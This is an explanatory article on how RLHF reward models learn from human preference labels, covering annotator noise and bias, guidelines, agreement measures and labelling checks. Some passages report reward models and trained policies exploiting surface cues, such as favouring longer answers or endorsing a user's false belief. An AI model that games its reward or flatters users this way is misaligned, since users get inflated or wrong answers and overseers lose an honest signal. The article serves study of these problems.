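# Human oversight of reward model training: annotator bias and edge-case failures

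## What a reward model learns from people's comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good answer but people can tell a better answer from a worse one. Training takes far more judgements than people could supply, so developers first train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward model then scores answers from the model being trained, called the policy, which learns to write answers that score highly.

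*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that learning from people's comparisons could work with modern neural networks. The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by asking contractors to compare video clips one or two seconds long. The contractors gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and produced InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked the resulting model's answers. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings and trained the language model to score highly on it.

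### From a comparison to a score

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a label recording which answer a person preferred. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue. Answer A is short and correct, answer B is longer and friendlier but gets the physics wrong, and the annotator (the person who compares the answers) picks A. The label records that choice, but not the reason for it or whether A is a good answer. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is often only the better of those on offer, and that both may be wrong.

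Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by asking annotators to rank four to nine answers at once, which yielded 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Some teams also ask how much better the preferred answer is, but they commonly train the model only on which answer was preferred.

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

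P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the reward gap. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving an estimate of who will win. Predictions depend only on the difference, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change them, which is why the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

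Training adjusts the scores to reduce a loss, which for each pair is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still uses this loss. Suppose A's score is 1 higher than B's. If the next label favours A, the loss is 0.31 and the scores change only slightly. If it favours B, the loss is 1.31 and the scores change almost three times as much, in the opposite direction. These changes cancel out when 73% of the labels favour A. In general, if a share p of the labels favours A, the loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the labels.

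| Share of labels favouring A | Reward gap that fits them best |
|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 53% | 0.12 |
| 68% | 0.75 |
| 73% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.39 |

A reward model learns the proportion of labels that favor each response, whatever produced those labels. In practice, most pairs get only one label or a few, and the model pools what it learns across similar pairs, so the proportion it learns is the one among similar comparisons.

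### From scores to a trained policy

Once the reward model exists, the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this process drifts towards strange answers on which the reward model's scores no longer match what people would say. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the policy's probabilities for each answer move away from the original ones. The policy maximises

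average reward − λ × KL(policy, starting model)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use as their starting point: the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Take two answers that the starting model wrote equally often, with a reward gap of 1. At λ = 1 the ideal policy writes the better-scored one 2.7 times as often as the other. At λ = 0.5 the ratio is 7.4, and at λ = 0.1 it is about 22,000. A small error in the gap can thus become a large change in behaviour when the penalty is weak.

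Real training only approximates this solution, and some developers do without the KL penalty. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained their policies with no effective KL term.

### Noise and bias in the labels

The effect of annotators' mistakes depends on whether they consistently favour one kind of answer. Label noise means errors with no consistent direction. Suppose 80% of people, reading carefully, prefer the correct answer about the sky, but a fifth of all labels then flip at random because somebody misclicked or skimmed. The share of labels favouring the correct answer becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. The reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75 but stays positive, so the policy still learns to prefer the correct answer. Random flips could reverse the order only if they affected more than half the labels.

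Collecting more labels on the pair makes it less likely that the majority will favour the wrong answer. The chance is 19% with five labels and less than one in a thousand with 101. But more labels do not restore the original gap of 1.39, because the flips dilute the proportions however many labels there are. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this dilution in their formula by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95% however large the gap.

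Experiments with artificial noise support this tolerance. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models averaged 0.843 on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test for reward models, when trained on clean labels, and 0.757 after the researchers made half the training labels arbitrary. In one run in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend found with clean labels persisted, though the data fit it slightly less closely, and the researchers suspect that more samples are needed for the noise to average out. Both teams generated their errors randomly, so the results don't show that reward models tolerate errors that people share.

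Label bias is a consistent lean in people's choices. In the same pair, if half of the people who would have chosen A on a careful reading instead choose B on sight because it is longer, 40% of labels favour A and the gap is −0.41. The reward model learns to prefer the wrong answer, even though it has learned correctly from its data. Collecting more labels raises the chance that the majority favours the wrong answer, from 68% with five labels to 98% with 101.

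A reward model also learns much smaller leans in the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what would happen if strain shifted annotators' preferences. If a fifth of labels come from annotators under strain, and each of those labels is 15 percentage points more likely to favour one kind of answer, an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the reward gap moves by 0.12. That hardly matters for one pair, but it gives every answer of the favoured kind the same small advantage. The paper presents a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, and nobody has measured such a shift in preference labelling, but the arithmetic applies to any lean.

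The two authors also calculate the effect of correlated errors, which can arise when annotators share an employer and a schedule. A thousand annotators in clusters of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Even unbiased errors therefore average out far more slowly than they would if all thousand annotators were independent.

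Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result for the bias towards answers that endorse a user's false belief. They assume unlimited data and preferences that the Bradley-Terry formula can fit. The average reward gap between endorsing and correcting answers then has the same sign as the average log-odds that annotators prefer the endorsing answer. If annotators favour endorsement 55 to 45 on nine pairs and correction 95 to 5 on a tenth, the average still favours correction, because the tenth pair's log-odds are larger in magnitude than those of the other nine combined. If the formula fits the preferences badly, the theorem guarantees nothing unless the bias exceeds the fitting error.

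They also tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they scored 64 responses that endorsed the wrong answer and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. This shows that a tilt toward agreeing with the user is common in reward models, but the test did not examine annotators' labels, so it does not show how much of the tilt came from them.

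The training loss does not show whether a reward model has learned a bias. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes reward models that exploit surface cues because those cues predict the chosen answer in the preference data. A model that ignored them would fit its labels worse and so have a higher loss.

### Rare cases and ambiguous cases

Reward models also fail on edge cases, a term people use for two different situations. A rare case is a kind of prompt or answer that hardly appears in the training data but that a careful expert could judge, such as a question about drug doses for a patient with an unusual kidney disease. An ambiguous case is a comparison on which informed people disagree or for which the annotators' guideline gives no answer, such as a choice between a frank and a gentle reply to someone whose business is failing.

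*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from samples unlike the training data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from inconsistent labelling. An ordinary reward model shows neither, because it gives each answer only a single score. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that this score leaves out the uncertainty that comes from learning on a finite dataset. When two answers get nearly the same score, it may be because many annotators split evenly on similar comparisons, or because the model has never seen anything like them.

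Rare cases and ambiguous cases need different remedies. A rare case needs more labels from people who can judge it. When people split evenly on an ambiguous case, more labels would only measure the split more precisely, so somebody has to decide what the guideline should say or whose judgement counts, or else accept the split and record it.

A reward model can be unsure because it has learned too little about a case (epistemic uncertainty) or because people disagree about it, and telling these apart takes extra measurements. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates the first from the disagreement among several value estimators, and the second from the spread of several people's ratings of the same item. Careless labelling also produces a spread, so a spread doesn't always mean that people disagree about the item. Until experts have labelled a rare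 case, developers can limit the damage by strengthening the drift penalty wherever the reward model is very unsure, as the survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) recommends.

The common practice of leaving out unclear cases is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it can lead to edge-case failures. Christiano and colleagues left out pairs that people marked as impossible to compare, and Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. The reward model therefore sees few unclear cases in training, but it will still score any that turn up later. Ouyang and colleagues, whose annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, left open how their models behave on inputs where people disagree.

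### Where people can intervene

People can intervene when they label the data, when they re-check some of the labels, and when they test the trained reward model. Guidelines and the choice of annotators can keep a bias out of the data. Reviewers, who check or correct annotators' work, can catch noise, but they will catch a bias only if they do not share it. Testers can look for a bias directly in the reward model's scores, for example by comparing the scores of a counterfactual pair, which is two answers that differ in one feature, such as length. This works even when the annotators and reviewers all shared the bias, as long as someone thinks to test for that feature.

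### Human labels among other rewards in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and code, developers mostly use automatic checks, such as comparing an answer with a known solution or running software tests. Plesner and colleagues call these verifiable rewards the "method of choice" for eliciting reasoning. Such rewards require a task with a clear right answer, as *RubricHub* (2026) notes, but many requests to chatbots have none. In his course lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says preferences apply to questions like these, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder.

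Written scoring rubrics extend checking to some of those cases. A rubric lists weighted criteria, a judge model decides whether an answer meets each one, and the reward is the sum of the weights for the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive weights. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for advising a check-up and 3 for naming the warning signs, and subtracts 4 for an invented dose. An answer that does all three scores (5 + 3 − 4) / 8 = 0.5. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites recent technical reports as signs that such rewards matter in large-scale training. People still have to choose the criteria and their weights, and the judge model also makes errors. Plesner and colleagues found that the judge that agreed most with a reference did not reliably train the best policy, though very weak judges could do harm. They used other AI models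 as references and did not determine which errors caused which outcomes.

AI models also label preference pairs directly, and the worry is that they replace the noise in human labels with bias. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates this with erratic human annotators and an AI labeller that is perfectly consistent but biased in a fixed direction. The simulation assumes this bias rather than measuring it in real AI labellers, but if the assumption is roughly right, collecting many cheap AI labels will not remove the bias.

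Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the newest models is not publicly known, and that many new projects skip human data because of its cost and difficulty. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

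## How preference labelling is staffed, instructed and checked

Developers usually buy preference labels from a data vendor, which recruits and pays the annotators. In the contracts that Lambert describes, the buyer and vendor first agree on detailed written instructions. A small contract, worth about $500,000, might then run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. They use the early batches to adjust the work, and the buyer expects to discard more of these than of the later ones.

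OpenAI and NVIDIA have published some of the more detailed accounts of preference labelling. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) documents how OpenAI collected comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and Ouyang and colleagues followed a similar procedure for InstructGPT. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how NVIDIA used about 1,000 annotators to build an open dataset of 10,681 prompts with two answers each.

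### Recruitment and screening

Ouyang and colleagues judged candidate labellers on four things. The first two were how often candidates agreed with the researchers when flagging toxic, political or otherwise upsetting text, and when ranking answers by quality. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and an average grade of 6, but used their own judgement to make the final choice.

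Such a test removes people who misunderstand the task or don't read carefully, but it cannot correct a bias the researchers hold themselves, because their labels are the answer key. A candidate who notices something the researchers missed loses marks. There is also no sign that the test made the annotators more consistent. An unscreened group from the same vendors agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group.

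The same team checked whether its reward model had learned only the habits of particular annotators. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the fifth group and 72.4% on the groups used for training, so most of what the model learned also applied to new annotators. But all five groups had passed the same test and worked from the same instructions, and this check would not have revealed a bias they all shared.

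Recruitment also limits which prompts get labels. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues hired English speakers in the United States who had no particular expertise in coding, so they removed prompts that were in other languages or contained code. This kept uninformed labels out of the data, but it made such prompts rare cases for any reward model trained on HelpSteer2 alone. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), which Lambert lists among the largest recent public collections of human preferences, covers a wider range of tasks and several languages.

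### Guidelines

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few annotators and discussed their disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. The instructions list six qualities of a good summary in order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style. They give no fixed rule for trading these qualities off, so annotators had to learn how to do so from practice and feedback.

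Clear guidelines reduce errors caused by annotators understanding the task differently. Wang and colleagues, for example, had to specify whether a coherent answer must fit the earlier turns of the conversation, and how to judge helpfulness when the prompt itself is unclear. If such questions are left open, two careful annotators can score the same answer differently without either making a mistake.

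A fault in the guideline, however, affects everyone who follows it. Ouyang and colleagues instructed annotators to reward humility about what one can know. The resulting model, InstructGPT, sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball at high speed, it listed several possible outcomes. The researchers suspect that annotators rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned to do so too, but they did not test this. If they are right, comparing annotators' labels would not have exposed the problem, because those who followed the instruction would have agreed.

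The InstructGPT guidelines also changed between training and testing. Annotators put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the reward model's training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation of the policy. The researchers describe these last two as what they really cared about.

### Interface and rating scale

The order in which annotators read a summary and its source can expose errors. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, annotators wrote down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post. Someone who already knows the story fills in the gaps of a vague summary without noticing them. The annotators then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

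For InstructGPT, annotators scored each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about faults such as harmful advice, and then ranked all the answers, with ties encouraged. The yes-or-no questions record a fault even when the faulty answer ranks first. They don't help with faults that the annotator doesn't notice or that depend on facts not shown on the screen. Ouyang and colleagues dropped a question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful" because it made annotators guess too much about how people would use the answer.

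Wang and colleagues asked annotators to give each answer separate scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They showed two answers per prompt, instead of the four in their earlier dataset, to make the work less tiring. Annotators scored the two one after the other so that a much better answer would get a much higher score. Separate scores let researchers check which qualities annotators reward. The correlation between helpfulness and verbosity was 0.06, down from 0.26 in the earlier dataset, so annotators had little overall tendency to rate wordy answers as more helpful. They could still have favoured wordy answers on certain kinds of prompt.

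Some scales have a midpoint for ties, while others have an even number of points and force a choice. An annotator with no preference may then pick at random, which adds noise, or always pick the longer answer, which adds bias. Lambert notes that researchers know little about how small changes to an interface affect people's choices.

### Test comparisons

To find careless annotators, projects mix in comparisons that somebody has already judged and check how often the annotators agree with the researchers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 10% to 20% of each annotator's comparisons came from a shared pool, and the researchers sometimes labelled comparisons too. The researchers showed annotators the disagreements, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers.

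Screening annotators by how often they match researchers' choices is more reliable with more test comparisons. On two-way choices, a random chooser would match the researchers half the time. OpenAI's summarisation annotators matched them 77% of the time on one well-studied subset. With 10 test comparisons and a pass mark of 7, about 17% of random choosers would pass and about 18% of annotators as good as OpenAI's would fail. With 50 comparisons and a pass mark of 32, those figures fall to about 3% and 1%.

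Test items also have to look like ordinary ones. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI project, describes how the vendor Scale mixed benchmark items into freelancers' work. At first, the freelancers couldn't tell them apart because the same model had written the answers in both. As training changed the policy, its new answers became distinguishable from those in the benchmark items, and an annotator who noticed could have taken care only over the benchmark items.

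The summarisation researchers used a different kind of repeated item to detect changes in annotators' criteria over time. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of an early model. If the criteria had shifted, the share of wins for the human summaries should have changed, but it stayed about constant. This check cannot detect a bias present from the start.

### Agreement rates and Cohen's kappa

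The agreement rate is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Both OpenAI projects report rates of about 73%, which is less impressive than it sounds because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If two options each get half the labels, chance agreement is 50%, so an agreement rate of 73% gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46.

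Chance agreement rises when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators each flag 10% of answers as unsafe. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of answers, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

For scores on a scale, Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Their first helpfulness labels had a weighted kappa of 0.465, which is not comparable with the 0.46 above.

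Neither measure shows whether the labels are right. Two annotators who make independent mistakes 16% of the time agree on about 73% of two-way choices. Two who share a misconception agree wherever it applies, which raises their agreement rate. Comparing annotators with researchers doesn't fully solve this. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on the subset where annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. The margins of error overlap, but the researchers, whose labels served as the standard, were no more consistent than the annotators.

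The kind of disagreement matters as well as the rate. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) compared highly educated annotators who had several rounds of training with outside annotators hired from the general public. Both groups judged 209 pairs of answers from a language model made by the Chinese company Baichuan, marking the first answer as better than, worse than or equal in quality to the second. Their labels were consistent on 70% of the pairs and opposite on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference in quality and the other saw none. When the researchers considered only better-or-worse judgements, consistency rose to 77% and opposite labels to 6.5%.

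Opposite labels harm a reward model more than a label of "same" does, because they push the scores in opposite directions, while "same" favours neither answer. On this evidence, outside annotators rarely reverse an expert's preference but often miss a difference or see one where the expert does not. However, the sample is small and comes from one company's internal prompts, and nobody independently confirmed that the experts were right.

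### Repeated labels and majority votes

Giving the same comparison to several people and taking the most common label reduces noise. Suppose five annotators vote and each is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong when at least three of them do:

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.16

Voting reduces the error from 30% to 16%. A shared misconception raises it, as does the shared preference for the longer answer about the sky. If enough annotators believe the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains that each has a 60% chance of choosing the wrong answer, the vote is wrong 68% of the time, more often than a single annotator.

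Combining labels can improve accuracy less than the formula for independent errors predicts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Three independent annotators who are each right 72% of the time would reach 81%. The shortfall could be due to errors that annotators share, a mixture of easy and very hard comparisons, or the researchers' own inconsistency.

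Repeated labels cost money that could buy labels on new comparisons, and both OpenAI projects usually collected only one per comparison. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this hides where annotators disagree. Wang and colleagues had at least three annotators score each answer, and added two more if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. The average was 3.41 annotators per answer, which implies that about a fifth of the answers needed the extra two. If the first annotators all made the same mistake, their scores would be similar and no extra annotators would be added.

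### Review and adjudication

After the annotators come the reviewers. For HelpSteer2, the vendor put each annotation through at least two human reviews as well as automatic checks. It also removed the work of annotators whom it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with the rest. Wang and colleagues report how the weighted kappa changed:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Verbosity |
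|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.342 |
| After clearer guidelines, review and selection | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.548 |

The team changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much the reviewers contributed to these increases. Part of the increase is also automatic, because where five people had scored an answer, the team kept the three scores that agreed most. If five people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the closest three would produce perfect agreement from random answers. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, but it still raises agreement. Removing annotators who disagree with the majority can also remove the few who know better.

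Agreement on coherence remained low even at the end, perhaps because the average score was 3.64 out of 4. When nearly every answer gets a high mark, annotators will often agree by chance, which tends to keep kappa low, as in the example of the unsafe answers.

When a label remains in dispute, a reviewer can rule on that case or send the guideline back for revision. A ruling corrects only that label, while a revised guideline can prevent the same dispute over later ones. OpenAI's summarisation researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion increases agreement, but the agreement rate is the same whether someone points out a mistake or one person gives way. Some disputes are about preferences rather than errors, and a ruling on these only records whose preference prevailed.

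### Filtering

The last check before training is deciding which labels to exclude. Wang and colleagues dropped about 10% of their samples in this final step because the helpfulness scores still differed by more than two points. Across all stages, they and the vendor excluded about half of the annotations. The researchers recognise that such differences can reflect taste as well as misunderstanding, so the filter removes some ambiguous cases along with the careless labels.

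A reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2, and 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer. It is hard to say how much of this difference came from the filtering, because HelpSteer2 also used different prompts and took its answers from stronger models.

OpenAI's summarisation team tested filtering more directly and found that it generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than omitting them, and leaving out annotators with poor agreement rates did not help. This is consistent with random error, since a label that is right 60% of the time still carries some information. It doesn't show that filtering is useless against bias, because sharing its annotators' bias makes a reward model better at predicting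 their labels.

### Project Lily

More recently, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a report based on leaked documents for the news site 404 Media, revealed that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors rating ChatGPT's answers to real users' prompts. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the prompt, sometimes with a summary of the user's earlier conversations. The contractor then summarises what the user wants and rates and critiques a set of answers.

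In its account of the report, the Italian technology site Punto Informatico says that contractors compare four answers, note at least three points on which an answer meets or misses the expected behaviour, and justify their choice in writing. The rating scale runs from 1, for an unacceptable answer, to 7, for one that would be hard to improve. According to International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the desired behaviour includes less flattery, fewer emojis and more restrained language. With these instructions, OpenAI is trying to counter biases it already knows about in ChatGPT's style.

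A reviewer can use the written parts to check whether the contractor misread the user's request or gave a poor reason for a high score. They are less useful for finding factual errors that the contractor never noticed. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* notes that contractors flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, and infers that other teams probably do. A fluent answer with a subtle error could therefore score well in this project. One contractor also complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. If so, a score of 5 may not mean the same thing from one month to the next.

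Contractors have instructions to escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise possible safety concerns. Escalation takes the decision away from someone who may lack the training or authority to make it, but only if the contractor recognises the problem. OpenAI also uses a model to remove personal details from the conversations before contractors see them, but the company acknowledges that the model misses some.

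The leaked material does not identify the model that these ratings help to train, as The Insider notes in *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. Cox does not establish whether the ratings are used to train a reward model. OpenAI could also use them to evaluate models or to select good answers for a model to imitate. Project Lily is therefore evidence of how a leading developer organised human rating in 2026, but perhaps not of how it trains reward models.

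### Annotators who use AI or choose at random

All these checks assume that the labels come from people trying to judge the answers. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) described contractors who had handed their work to AI models. He spoke to three people working on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand contractors. Two of them knew of dismissals for using AI, and one contractor shared what looked like a termination letter. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, told him it bans this and immediately removes anyone it catches. One contractor claimed to see it "all the time", but nobody has published a measured rate.

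Contractors who review others' work look for signs of chatbot use in the form of repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. Their instructions are to judge the overall pattern and not to explain their suspicions, because an explanation would help people hide their chatbot use. They may not use AI-detection software, which the instructions describe as unreliable. These methods can catch someone who pastes in a critique written by a chatbot, but are less likely to catch someone who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then writes the critique unaided.

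Agreement checks may even reward an annotator who secretly copies an AI's labels. Yan and colleagues had an AI system based mainly on GPT-4 label 85 pairs, chosen largely because the experts and the outside annotators had disagreed about them. The AI labels matched the experts' on 64% of these pairs, so an outside annotator who copied them could have agreed with the experts more often than an honest colleague. And if several annotators consult the same model, their votes are no longer independent, and the model's biases enter the data as human preferences.

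A fourth contractor, who had worked for AI companies that Cox does not name, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters, and arithmetic supports this for common prompts. If 80% of careful annotators prefer an answer and 5% of all labels come from people who choose at random, that answer's share of the labels falls to 78.5%. If those people reverse the careful choice instead, it falls to 77%. Test comparisons should also quickly expose anyone who consistently picks the worse answer, because that person would agree with the researchers far less often than chance. The risk is greater for rare cases, where a single annotator may supply most of the labels.

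## Label biases that come from how an answer looks and sounds

Honest annotators can still give biased labels if judging an answer's substance takes more time or knowledge than they have. Checking a drug dose means finding a reliable source, whereas anyone can see at a glance that an answer is longer, neatly laid out, confident or in agreement with the user. These features often accompany good answers, so an annotator who relies on them may choose the better answer more often than chance and pass the usual agreement checks.

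Even an occasional habit of picking the longer answer can affect the labels. Suppose length plays no part in four-fifths of comparisons, so the longer answer wins half of them, and annotators pick the longer answer in the remaining fifth. The longer answer then wins 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 60% of all comparisons.

An overall impression can also affect how people judge particular qualities. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowdworkers some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Such answers are irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and the crowdworkers were told to judge facts regardless of the request. They still marked these answers as factually wrong more often. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression and then find faults to match it.

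Raters also penalize faults more when they are easy to see. In the same study, one group of crowdworkers marked errors and another rated overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers agreed most about refusals and least about factual errors, which take more work to check.

### Length

A longer answer can look more thorough to someone who hasn't checked what the extra text contributes. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how well length alone predicts people's choices in 19,600 comparisons from WebGPT, an OpenAI project in which people chose between long answers to questions. Always choosing the longer answer matched the human label 55.7% of the time. This rate would be expected if annotators decided about one pair in nine on length alone and length played no part in the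 rest.

The same rule matched 59.6% of labels in a dataset based on Stack Exchange votes and 63.1% in a dataset with synthetic labels, but only the WebGPT figure comes from annotators. None of these figures isolates the effect of length, because longer answers often contain more information. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive. Raters may have used length as a shortcut for judging quality, preferred more detail, or both.

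The lean towards longer answers was much stronger in the reward model than in the labels. The model that Singhal and colleagues trained on the WebGPT data predicted 61.5% of people's choices, about six points better than the length rule. Yet within sets of eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average linear correlation of 0.72 with length. The researchers found that the model learned little from most of the training pairs, and that its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. A feature that explains only a few labels can therefore dominate the scores if little else is easy to learn.

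Training a policy on these scores increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). To see how much of the increase in reward came from length, the researchers compared answers from before and after training that fell in the same 20-token length band. Only 2% of the increase remained. This estimate is rough because few answers from the two stages had similar lengths. With a stronger drift penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15% remained.

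The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers by how close they were to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the reward model. The judges simulated human annotators and may have favoured length themselves.

These experiments used a small language model from 2023, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems. It may also depend on how annotation is done, since annotators who scored helpfulness and verbosity separately for HelpSteer2 showed almost no overall preference for wordy answers.

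### Formatting and complex language

Headings, bullet points and bold type make an answer easier to scan, and they can make a poorly reasoned answer look organised. In ordinary preference data, their effect is hard to separate from that of length because formatted answers are often longer. Researchers can separate the two with a counterfactual pair, showing annotators the same sentences as a paragraph and as a list. Any consistent preference must then come from the layout.

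Annotators might prefer the list simply because it is easier to read, which is a good reason to choose it. Researchers can therefore also ask them which version is more accurate. If they pick the list, the layout has changed their judgement of accuracy, which layout cannot affect.

Complex language can hide faults in a similar way. Hosking and colleagues told models to use long words and technical terms, without showing this instruction to the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers marked 3.2% of the resulting answers as repetitive, while the researchers, who checked a sample themselves, marked 15.2%. When the models had no instruction about style, the figures were 3.2% and 5.1%. However, complex wording made little difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

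### Confident tone

People often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, and an annotator who doesn't know the subject has little else to judge an answer by. Hosking and colleagues tested this by telling five language models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively, or cautiously and as if unfamiliar with the topic. The tasks were summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. Separate groups of crowdworkers marked errors, rated overall quality and rated how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers then marked errors themselves in a sample of 300 answers to estimate the true error rates.

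| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowdworkers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers reported one |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers reported errors about eleven times as often as crowdworkers for assertive answers and less than twice as often for cautious ones. These figures exclude refusals. The cautious answers probably contained fewer errors, because they tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, but that cannot explain why crowdworkers found more errors in them than in the assertive answers.

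The sample contained only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. The researchers designed the experiment and acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. But the gap between their labels and the crowdworkers' is too large for a few disputed answers to explain.

The crowdworkers may have missed some of the errors because they had too little time. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They received 60 pence for each pair of answers, and the median pay across the project was more than £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical crowdworker spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error.

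The study measured error reports and ratings, so it doesn't directly show how often a confident answer wins a preference comparison. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), but this could partly be because better answers sound more confident. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, also sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar quality ratings. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in other ways.

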